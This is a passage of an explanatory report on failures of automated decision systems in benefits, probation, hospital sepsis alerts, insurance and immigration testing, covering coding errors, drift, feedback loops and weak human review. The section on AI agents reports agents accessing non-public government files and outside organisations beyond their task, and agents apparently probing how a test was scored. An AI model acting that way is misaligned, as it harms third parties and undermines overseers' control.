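The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, and in 2017 it began refunding $20.8 million. Claimants had meanwhile brought a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. It ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for more than 3,000 people, an average of at most about $6,700 each. Few of the accused qualified because the settlement covered only people whose pay or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Four claimants sued the contractors instead and settled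 for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, to pay for aides who help elderly and disabled people at home. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours each person needed. Since then, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018), an assessor has entered the answers to a long questionnaire into a computer program, which uses about 60 of them to place the person in a category with a fixed number of hours. InterRAI, a nonprofit group of health researchers, designed the method. A private vendor supplied the software, and the state chose the hours for each category.

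Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that 47 per cent of participants lost hours of care. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. On some questions, a score of three instead of four could reduce a person's care by dozens of hours a month. One assessor recorded no foot problems for a client because the client was an amputee.

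The software also had two faults that nobody in the state government had noticed. The vendor had installed a version of the method that did not account for diabetes, and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. Brant Fries, InterRAI's president, later told the state that the diabetes omission had harmed about 19 per cent of beneficiaries. The cerebral palsy fault changed the results for hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours.

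The vendor's president admitted the cerebral palsy error but denied that omitting diabetes was an error, because New York used the same version. Fries also denied it was an error and called the choice of version "very, very marginal", though his report found that the other version suited Arkansas slightly better. The vendor had used its version by mistake, so nobody had weighed it against the alternative, even if leaving out diabetes might be defensible.

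A lawsuit exposed both faults. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in 2016 on behalf of Bradley Ledgerwood, whose hours had also fallen from 56 to 32, and Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old whose hours had fallen from 46 to 35. The lawyers did not yet know an algorithm was involved. In court, the plaintiffs' attorney, Kevin De Liban, asked Fries to work out Jacobs's category from her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted the software had used the wrong calculation and said the state would restore her hours.

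Working one case by hand before the launch could have revealed the fault. De Liban told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half the state had no staff who could explain the algorithm, and that it had not estimated the size of the cuts. Individual appeals helped little because claimants could not discover a coding error. At one point, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds.

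The courts ruled on whether the state had given proper notice and did not decide whether the software was accurate. In 2016, a federal judge found that the state had not properly told people how it was changing their hours. The state improved its letters and went back to using the algorithm. In May 2018, a state judge banned the algorithm until the department had properly adopted rules for it (Associated Press, 2018). The state changed systems in 2019. In 2023, it settled another suit, brought by three people in the same programme, for $460,000.

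Even correct software would have left many people with less help. The diabetes omission harmed 19 per cent of people, but 47 per cent lost hours, so at least 28 per cent lost them for some other reason. The cerebral palsy error explains some of these losses, but the state had also decided how many hours each category should get, and correcting the software would not have changed that decision.

### Swapped formulas in Dutch probation

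*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 audit by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), shows that such errors can persist even in a simple, public formula. It examines OXREC, which probation officers use about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime. Their advice goes to prosecutors and judges. Researchers at Oxford developed and published the formula, which uses only 13 facts about a person.

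The inspectors compared the software with the published formula and found three faults, all present since the service introduced the tool in 2018:

- The programmers had swapped the formula for prisoners with the formula for people who were not in prison.
- The software treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner.
- One weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made drug users look less likely to reoffend.

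The two prison-related faults cancelled out for short-term prisoners. The software wrongly classed them as non-prisoners, but it also swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so they correctly received the prisoners' formula. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

The inspectors simulated every possible combination of answers and estimated that correct use would have put about 21 per cent of cases in a different risk category, usually a higher one. The tool had underestimated the risk of general reoffending in 75 per cent of the combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average. Real suspects are not spread evenly over all possible answers, so multiplying 21 per cent by 44,000 to get some 9,000 wrong categories a year would not give a reliable estimate. The inspectors did not examine how far wrong scores had changed officers' advice or judges' sentences.

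The press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) says that the probation service told its staff their own judgement was as reliable as "flipping a coin". An officer who believed this had little reason to question an odd score. The service has announced it will suspend the tool.

### Ordinary software errors?

A software engineer could reasonably object that these failures have little to do with AI. Programmers were making such mistakes in benefits systems long before anyone kept lists of AI incidents. Lecher cites the legal scholar Danielle Citron's example of Colorado, where programmers entered more than 900 incorrect rules in the mid-2000s, causing the state to deny Medicaid to pregnant women. The remedies are also familiar, since a buyer can require the vendor to pass acceptance tests, and claimants can sue under existing law on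 notice and fair procedure, as they did in Arkansas. On this view, counting such cases as AI accidents inflates the numbers and lets an agency blame advanced technology for a purchase it managed badly.

People who collect incidents have mostly chosen to include simpler systems. The AI Incident Database lists the Arkansas case as incident 110 and also has an entry for MiDAS. Hoffmann argues that policies aimed at the most capable models neglect the harm that simpler systems do. There is also a practical reason to include them, since outsiders often can't tell whether a program learned its rule or a programmer wrote it. De Liban had to sue before he found out that there was an algorithm.

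OXREC shows how hard it is to separate AI failures from ordinary software errors. Researchers derived its weights from data on past offenders, and programmers then copied one weight incorrectly. The inspectorate considers OXREC a high-risk AI system under European Union law, although the copying error it found was in ordinary code. Any learned model needs ordinary code around it, so it can fail in the same way.

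The engineer's objection is strongest for coding errors. Testing the software against its specification would have caught the cerebral palsy fault and the swapped formulas. But MiDAS could have passed such a test, because averaging wages was the agency's practice. To find that fault, someone who knows how unevenly people earn has to compare the system's findings with what happened, and a learned model needs the same check.

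It is therefore better for a taxonomy of automated decisions to include these failures but record the type of fault separately from the type of system. Someone studying only machine learning can then leave out the Arkansas case, and a state about to buy care-hours software can still find it.

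## Changed conditions, live testing and feedback

A program can pass every test before launch and still go wrong later because conditions have changed. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, because they record both a program's predictions and what happened to the patients.

### Three kinds of shift

Distributional shift covers several changes that need different remedies. Let x be the facts a program receives about a person and y the outcome it predicts.

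- *Case mix*, p(x), changes when the program sees different people. A hospital that cancels planned operations is left with sicker patients.
- *Prevalence*, p(y), changes when the outcome becomes rarer or more common, although people who have it look the same as before.
- The *relationship*, p(y|x), changes when the same facts about a person come to mean a different risk.

*The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives an example of a change in the relationship between an input and the outcome it predicts. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so a program can learn to treat the order as a warning sign. If the hospital then starts testing many more patients, an order becomes a much weaker sign of sepsis.

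Two properties of a program help to tell these changes apart. *Discrimination* is how well it ranks people by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates. In a well-calibrated program, about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent have the outcome. *Perioperative risk scores* describes two checks on calibration. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the overall observed rate. The calibration slope shows whether predictions are too extreme (below 1) or not extreme enough (above 1).

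| Change | What to monitor | What can still look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | Inputs, scores and the share of people flagged | Calibration |
| Prevalence | Calibration-in-the-large | AUROC |
| Relationship | Calibration slope and AUROC | Inputs |

These are the pure cases, and real changes are usually mixtures. A pure change in prevalence is the easiest to correct. If the outcome's frequency goes from p to q, then

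new odds = old odds × [q ÷ (1 − q)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)]

When a disease falls from 10 to 5 per cent of patients, a formula can adjust the model's predictions, so a predicted risk of 50 per cent should become 32 per cent. No such formula exists when the relationship between the model's inputs and the disease changes, and the developer has to collect new outcomes and retrain the model.

A hospital can check inputs the same day, but it has to wait for outcomes. *Validation is not enough* (2026) found that across several clinical systems, calibration deteriorated while the AUROC stayed acceptable for long periods. The deterioration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. A hospital that watches only the AUROC will therefore often notice the deterioration late. But *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*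 found calibration shifts in delirium and sepsis models that did not reduce their clinical usefulness.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells medical-record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. Its sepsis model calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, covering 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. It found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

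Their counts, at an alert threshold of 6, give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Only 12 per cent of those alerts were right, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It identified patients who had not received timely antibiotics in only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

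Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce alerts but miss more cases, and it wouldn't change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

It is less clear that distributional shift caused the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Counting predictions made after a doctor has ordered antibiotics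 makes a program look better than it is. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who worked on a later study, suspected that some of the model's inputs encoded doctors' own suspicions. Much of the gap may therefore have existed before the model reached any new hospital.

The COVID-19 pandemic is an example of changed conditions. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a sepsis model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained about them.

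Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, which removed many healthier patients, but this can explain only part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts. Even if none of the missing patients had an alert, the share would have reached only 14 per cent. The rest of the rise must come from new patients or from existing ones whose scores rose. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the alerts may have been correct warnings about very sick people. A rising alert rate is a reason to investigate, but a hospital needs data on patient outcomes to determine whether the model has failed.

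### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune to their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems.

| At a threshold that catches 60% of cases | First version | Second version |
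|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, but the threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

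The definition of sepsis still affects the result. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions, for the same patients and scores. A hospital that changes its definition mid-year could easily mistake the resulting change in AUROC for drift. The researchers found no drift between March and August 2024, a short period.

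Case mix had an even larger effect. Under the definition that gave an AUROC of 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. The overall figure includes 135,163 visits by people who went home, most of whom are easy to rank below someone with sepsis.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), compares two ways of validating Epic's sepsis model. Most validations use one score per patient, typically the highest, which gave an AUROC of 0.86 at three hospitals near Boston. Testing each hour whether the current score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, because early false alarms suppressed later warnings.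 The study used Epic's general version without local tuning, so a tuned version would probably do better. In the four-system study, scores from tuned versions had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Hourly evaluation still matters because nurses have to respond to each alert as it comes, without seeing the average for the whole stay.

### Slow drift in kidney-injury models

Drift can also build up over years without a sudden event. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven kept their discrimination but increasingly overestimated the risk. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a related Vanderbilt University thesis, also found stable discrimination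 and worsening calibration in models predicting death within 30 days.

This pattern would be expected if kidney injury became rarer, which is the explanation Challen and colleagues give, but it may be incomplete. A change in prevalence alone multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so it should affect all well-calibrated models about equally. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions did, so the patients had probably changed in other ways too. Davis and colleagues recommend updating a model when its performance starts to change quickly, instead of relying only on a yearly or twice-yearly schedule.

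The effect on patients can be modest. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates how a sepsis model from 2008–2010 would perform on 100 intensive care patients admitted in 2017–2019. Compared with its original performance, the model would miss one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and wrongly flag seven more of the 89 without it.

### Testing on the public

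A hospital or company has to try a program in new conditions to learn how it performs there. Most deployed decision systems don't explore in the 2016 paper's sense. Their developers train them on old records and then fix the weights, so the software applies the same calculation to everyone until somebody installs an update. Even the AI Clinician, which recommends doses for sepsis patients, learned only from records of past treatment.

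A public trial still has the same structure because the organisation learns from actions with uncertain outcomes while other people bear part of the risk, as the Uber and Tesla crashes showed.

Developers may be tempted to test live because it takes many cases to rule out rare harms. If a program does no serious harm in n independent cases, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of harm is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that it harms fewer than one person in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without an accident. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a trial of that size will harm three people on average. A pilot with 500 people and no accidents is compatible with a rate as high as about one in 170.

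Hospitals can avoid some of this risk with a silent test. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model produced scores for months that no clinician saw. But a silent test can't show how clinicians will respond to alerts, and it isn't always possible. The four health systems in the 2026 study already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care, so they could not run both versions silently.

### AI agents that reached outside systems

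AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, take actions while their developers train and evaluate them. In 2026, some of those actions affected organisations that had not agreed to take part.

In June, an OpenAI agent was looking for public data on government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. After failing to get it by the normal route, the agent gained access to non-public files in Australia's Medicare statistics portal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the prime minister said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI's agents also reached a crime-mapping tool and a fire-history service in New South Wales and a health reporting system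 in Victoria.

OpenAI did not notify the agency that runs the Medicare portal until 10 September. TechRadar gives both July and mid-August as when the company discovered the activity, so the delay was at least several weeks. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said its response "was not good enough" and agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

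Anthropic, a competitor, has had similar accidents. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company had set up the tests incorrectly. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no cases involving Australian government websites.

| Case | Closest 2016 category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal and other Australian services | Negative side effects | The agent pursued its task at the expense of someone else's system |
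| Attack on Hugging Face in July | Reward hacking | The agents were apparently trying to find out how the test was scored |
| Anthropic's tests | Safe exploration | Tests that should have been contained reached real organisations |

The Medicare case is the hardest to classify. If the agent's objective rewarded finding the figure and did not penalise unauthorised access, the problem would have remained even after perfect training, which makes it a side effect. If the objective did penalise such access but the agent had not yet learned to avoid it, the case belongs under safe exploration. Choosing between the two requires knowing how OpenAI trained the agent. Anthropic's case also involves an ordinary mistake in setting up a test, and the 2016 list has no category for that.

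The agent's breach is an accident under the definition used for other automated systems because OpenAI did not intend it, although it looks like an attack to the agency. But the agent made no decision about a patient or claimant, so a count of harmful automated decisions should keep such cases separate.

Finding these incidents is a problem of scalable oversight. OpenAI said it was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day.

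### When a prediction changes the data

A program that doesn't explore can still affect the records that it or its successor learns from. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol finds five offences wherever it goes. By chance, six patrols start in district A and four in district B. Every month the program predicts that the district with more recorded offences will have more again, and the police move one patrol there.

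| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Recorded in A | Recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 45 | 5 |

The prediction comes true every month. By the fourth month, district A has nine times as many recorded offences as B, although the true numbers are equal. Collecting more of the same data won't help. Dividing recorded offences by the number of patrols would reveal the error, since every patrol finds five offences. This check is less reliable in real districts, because a patrol may find more offences in a busy street than in a quiet one even where crime is equal.

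Sepsis alerts can similarly influence the records used to judge them. Under the definition Wong and colleagues used in 2026, a case counts as sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, a doubtful case can be recorded as sepsis and the alert counted as correct. The researchers acknowledge this and note that sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, but this is only partly reassuring because the hospitals were already using alerts from the old version. The silent test at Mass General Brigham is better evidence because nobody saw the scores. Its AUROC of 0.89 under similar criteria suggests that this effect does not explain most of the model's performance.

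Feedback can also make a useful program look faulty. Suppose a program correctly gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent risk of dying without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 because they treat anyone whose risk is above 20 per cent, and only 15 die. The program appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains it on the new records without accounting for treatment, it will predict a 15 per cent risk for similar patients, and doctors will stop treating them. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a diagnostic model called T-MACS, warns that using a model can reduce its accuracy by changing both the patients and what their test results predict.

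### Accurate predictions that do harm

Challen and colleagues described the danger of a self-fulfilling prognosis. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) worked out when it occurs in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

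Invented numbers show why the usual checks would miss this. Take 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

| | Fast-growing: alive after six months | Slow-growing: alive after six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 40 | 70 | 0.65 |
| After: only slow-growing treated | 20 | 70 | 0.75 |

Twenty more people die, and the model's discrimination improves because the patients it ranked lowest now do even worse. Good accuracy before launch does not prevent this harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment helps everyone and the hospital reserves it for those with the best prognosis, discrimination will stay the same or rise, regardless of how well the model performed on the old records. In their simulations, such harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects.

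Whether a rising AUROC is good news therefore depends on who gets the treatment and what doctors did before.

| Who gets treatment with the model | Earlier practice | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
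| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

Checking calibration would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted that 40 of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 did. But calibration can't show whether a change is good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after launch has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treat patients as they did before, or they have changed the treatment only where it has no effect. A hospital that withdraws every model whose calibration shifts will therefore withdraw some that save lives.

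The proofs cover a simple case where the model uses a single yes-or-no fact and doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, so the table is more of a warning than a diagnostic tool. The warning still applies to regulators, because Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrated on predictive performance.

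They recommend measuring what happens to patients, ideally in a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and not to others. Comparing results before and after launch is easier, but other changes in care can distort the comparison. The sepsis model still needs this kind of evidence. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study covered 227,091 encounters but was not designed to show whether the alerts reduced deaths.

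## Human review that fails to catch errors

When a model's statistics don't show a failure, the last safeguard is usually a person who reviews each result. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) treated scalable oversight as a training problem, because the designer could judge only a few of an agent's attempts.

The software produces a result about a claimant or patient, and a caseworker or doctor checks it. This review works only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong result and change it. Corrections during training can improve a system's later behaviour, but once the system has stopped learning, correcting one claim usually leaves it just as likely to repeat the mistake on the next.

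### How many errors survive a review

The fraud screen flags 900 dishonest claimants and 4,950 honest ones. Suppose a caseworker reads every flagged file before the office accuses anyone, and never clears a dishonest claimant.

| Share of honest people the reviewers clear | Honest people still accused | Honest people as a share of all accused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,950 | 85% |
| 30% | 3,465 | 79% |
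| 80% | 990 | 52% |

Good reviewers spare 2,475 more people than poor ones, but even they leave the office accusing more innocent people than guilty ones.

The office can't calculate these clearance rates from its own files, because it doesn't know who is honest. It can estimate them by mixing claims it has already verified as correct into the reviewers' cases. If reviewers clear 15 of 50 such claims, their true clearance rate is probably between 19 and 44 per cent.

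### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that the software did not have. For example, payslips for the weeks in question would have let staff at Michigan's unemployment agency catch some of the errors caused by averaging wages.

The caseworker also needs time. If a proper check takes an hour, the 5,850 flagged files would keep three or four full-time caseworkers busy for a year. If the office assigns only one, she has about 17 minutes per file. People who supervise automated cars may have far less time, and the Uber and Tesla crashes showed how easily their attention drifts. Hoffmann reports that American road safety investigators found many crashes in which the car returned control to the driver less than one second before impact.

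A skilled reviewer knows the subject well enough to doubt a plausible result. General knowledge of AI is a poor substitute. Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew little about AI relied on it more, while people who knew a lot tended to distrust it too much, which also made their decisions less accurate.

Even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time can't correct an error without the authority to change the decision. In the appeals against Idaho's care budgets, a claimant could lose even after persuading the official, because the official could not change the budget.

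### Opioid scores and the fear of prescribing

Reviewers must also be able to disagree with a system without being punished. NarxCare is an American program that uses prescription records to score each patient's risk of opioid misuse and overdose. Its developer says the score should inform decisions, not automate them. But as Hoffmann explains, many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states the police can use the data without a warrant to prosecute doctors and patients.

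A doctor who overrides a high score and turns out to be wrong may lose her licence. If she follows the score and leaves a patient in pain, she risks much less. Suppose 95 of 100 patients with high scores need the drug and five would misuse it. Refusing all 100 would harm 95 people but may still be safest for the doctor.

Hoffmann reports that prescribers rely heavily on the scores and have cut prescriptions even for patients who legitimately need them. People with chronic pain or several severe illnesses have suffered more pain as a result. The score's effect is hard to isolate because doctors who fear prosecution would be cautious anyway. A more accurate score would help some patients, but it would not make disagreeing with the score safer for doctors.

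### The UnitedHealth lawsuit

Plaintiffs in a pending American lawsuit over nH Predict, a program built by naviHealth, which is owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, dispute whether doctors made the decisions at all. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the program compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

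The plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the federal insurance programme for older people. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. The newsletter, which is critical of insurers, reports that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of medical professionals and knew that it had a 90 per cent error rate, according to the law firm AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs say that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The error rate across all denials would be 0.18 per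 cent if the rest were correct and over 99.9 per cent if the rest were wrong. The true rate is presumably well inside these limits, but it can't be estimated from the appeals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

The reversals also don't show that the program was at fault. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found that about 95 per cent of the appealed skilled-nursing denials they examined ended in approval. The figure was only slightly higher, at 97 per cent, for requests that naviHealth processed.

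More seriously, the newsletter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of about five hours. If the report is accurate and the target applied to individual stays, employees had almost no room to depart from the program's prediction.

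UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, said that the program is not used to make coverage decisions. Optum says it helps providers and families plan the care a patient may need, and that coverage depends on federal criteria and the terms of the plan.

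No court has decided who is right. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) recounts that a judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith to proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

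In the March 2026 order, the court required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the program works, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. UnitedHealth must also hand over evaluations of the employees who recommend care, but it does not have to disclose the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how employees used the predictions, but they will find it harder to show why a particular prediction was wrong.

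The court also cited a Senate staff report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the program in 2019. UnitedHealth introduced both at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

By August 2026, the two sides were disputing UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) opposes the attempt and argues that members overpaid for plans that promised review by clinicians. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to request class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

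### Voice recognition in English tests

In the British case of suspected cheating in English tests, reviewers often disagreed with the software. Hoffmann writes that voice recognition flagged 97 per cent of the recordings and reviewers still declared more than half of them invalid. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives a different sequence of events.

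| Step | Tests |
|---|---|
| Taken in 2011–2014 | 66,471, of which 58,458 in the UK |
| Flagged by voice recognition | 58,464 (88% of all tests) |
| Confirmed by two human listeners | 33,735 (58% of flagged tests) |
| Left in some doubt by the listeners | 24,729 (42% of flagged tests) |
| UK tests finally declared invalid | 33,663 (58% of UK tests) |

The testing company, ETS, finally classified 97 per cent of UK tests as invalid or questionable after the listeners had finished their review.

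Hoffmann suspects automation bias and anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first estimate one sees. Both may have played a part, but listeners who just accepted the software's results would have confirmed nearly all of them. Nobody measured how often the listeners were wrong, which is a clearer fault. ETS had never used voice recognition on this test, yet it ran no pilot and had no control group, such as a batch of recordings it knew to be genuine. It started with 19 listeners, and if they had done all the double checks, each would have judged about 6,150 recordings.

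A second listener, like a second fraud check, adds little if the same recordings mislead both listeners. If each listener wrongly confirms 30 per cent of genuine recordings, both will wrongly confirm 9 per cent if their errors are independent, but up to 30 per cent if they are not.

An expert commissioned by the National Union of Students estimated that the listeners' error rate could be as high as 30 per cent. The Home Office's expert estimated that well under 1 per cent of people were wrongly identified. One per cent of the invalid UK results is about 340 tests, and 30 per cent is about 10,100.

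The Home Office's expert started from a 2 per cent error rate in a pilot of another ETS test. Two per cent of all 66,471 tests is about 1,330, but the listeners had doubts about 24,729. Either the listeners gave the benefit of the doubt to more than 23,000 cheats, or the software did much worse on this test than in the pilot. The expert favoured the first explanation, but neither he nor the students' expert knew how well the listeners performed, and neither had access to many of the recordings.

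ETS then adjusted some results to match the pattern at each test centre. Its final count of invalid tests was 462 higher than the number the listeners had confirmed, so at least that many candidates were accused partly because of where they took the test.

The Home Office could also have acted as a reviewer, but for two years it cancelled visas without an expert opinion on the method. Its officials visited ETS, listened to some recordings and compared the pattern of scores with other tests. They did not investigate oddities that the National Audit Office later found. For example, 100 people with invalid speaking tests had scored too low to qualify for study in Britain, although hired impostors would be expected to score higher. ETS had also cleared only 93 people with the highest level of fluency, although similar tests have more top scorers.

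The auditors still thought large-scale cheating had probably taken place. About 92 per cent of the invalid tests had the scores of fluent English speakers, and courts had convicted 25 people of organised fraud. These facts support action against the test centres, but they don't show which candidates cheated.

The accused had trouble correcting mistakes. In 2016 the courts held that the ETS evidence was just strong enough to require the accused to show their innocence. Some could appeal only from abroad, until the courts ruled in December 2017 that such appeals did not protect their rights. By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, though not necessarily because of the test, and about 2,500 of them were forcibly removed. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. The appellant was found innocent in 17 per cent of them, and in another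 57 per cent the Home Office had not proved cheating.

### Experiments with clinicians

Medical researchers have run the kind of controlled comparison that ETS omitted. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of the 88 studies on diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians working with and without AI. In such comparisons, researchers typically randomise the order of the cases, or have clinicians read the same cases with and without AI, leaving a gap so that they forget the first reading.

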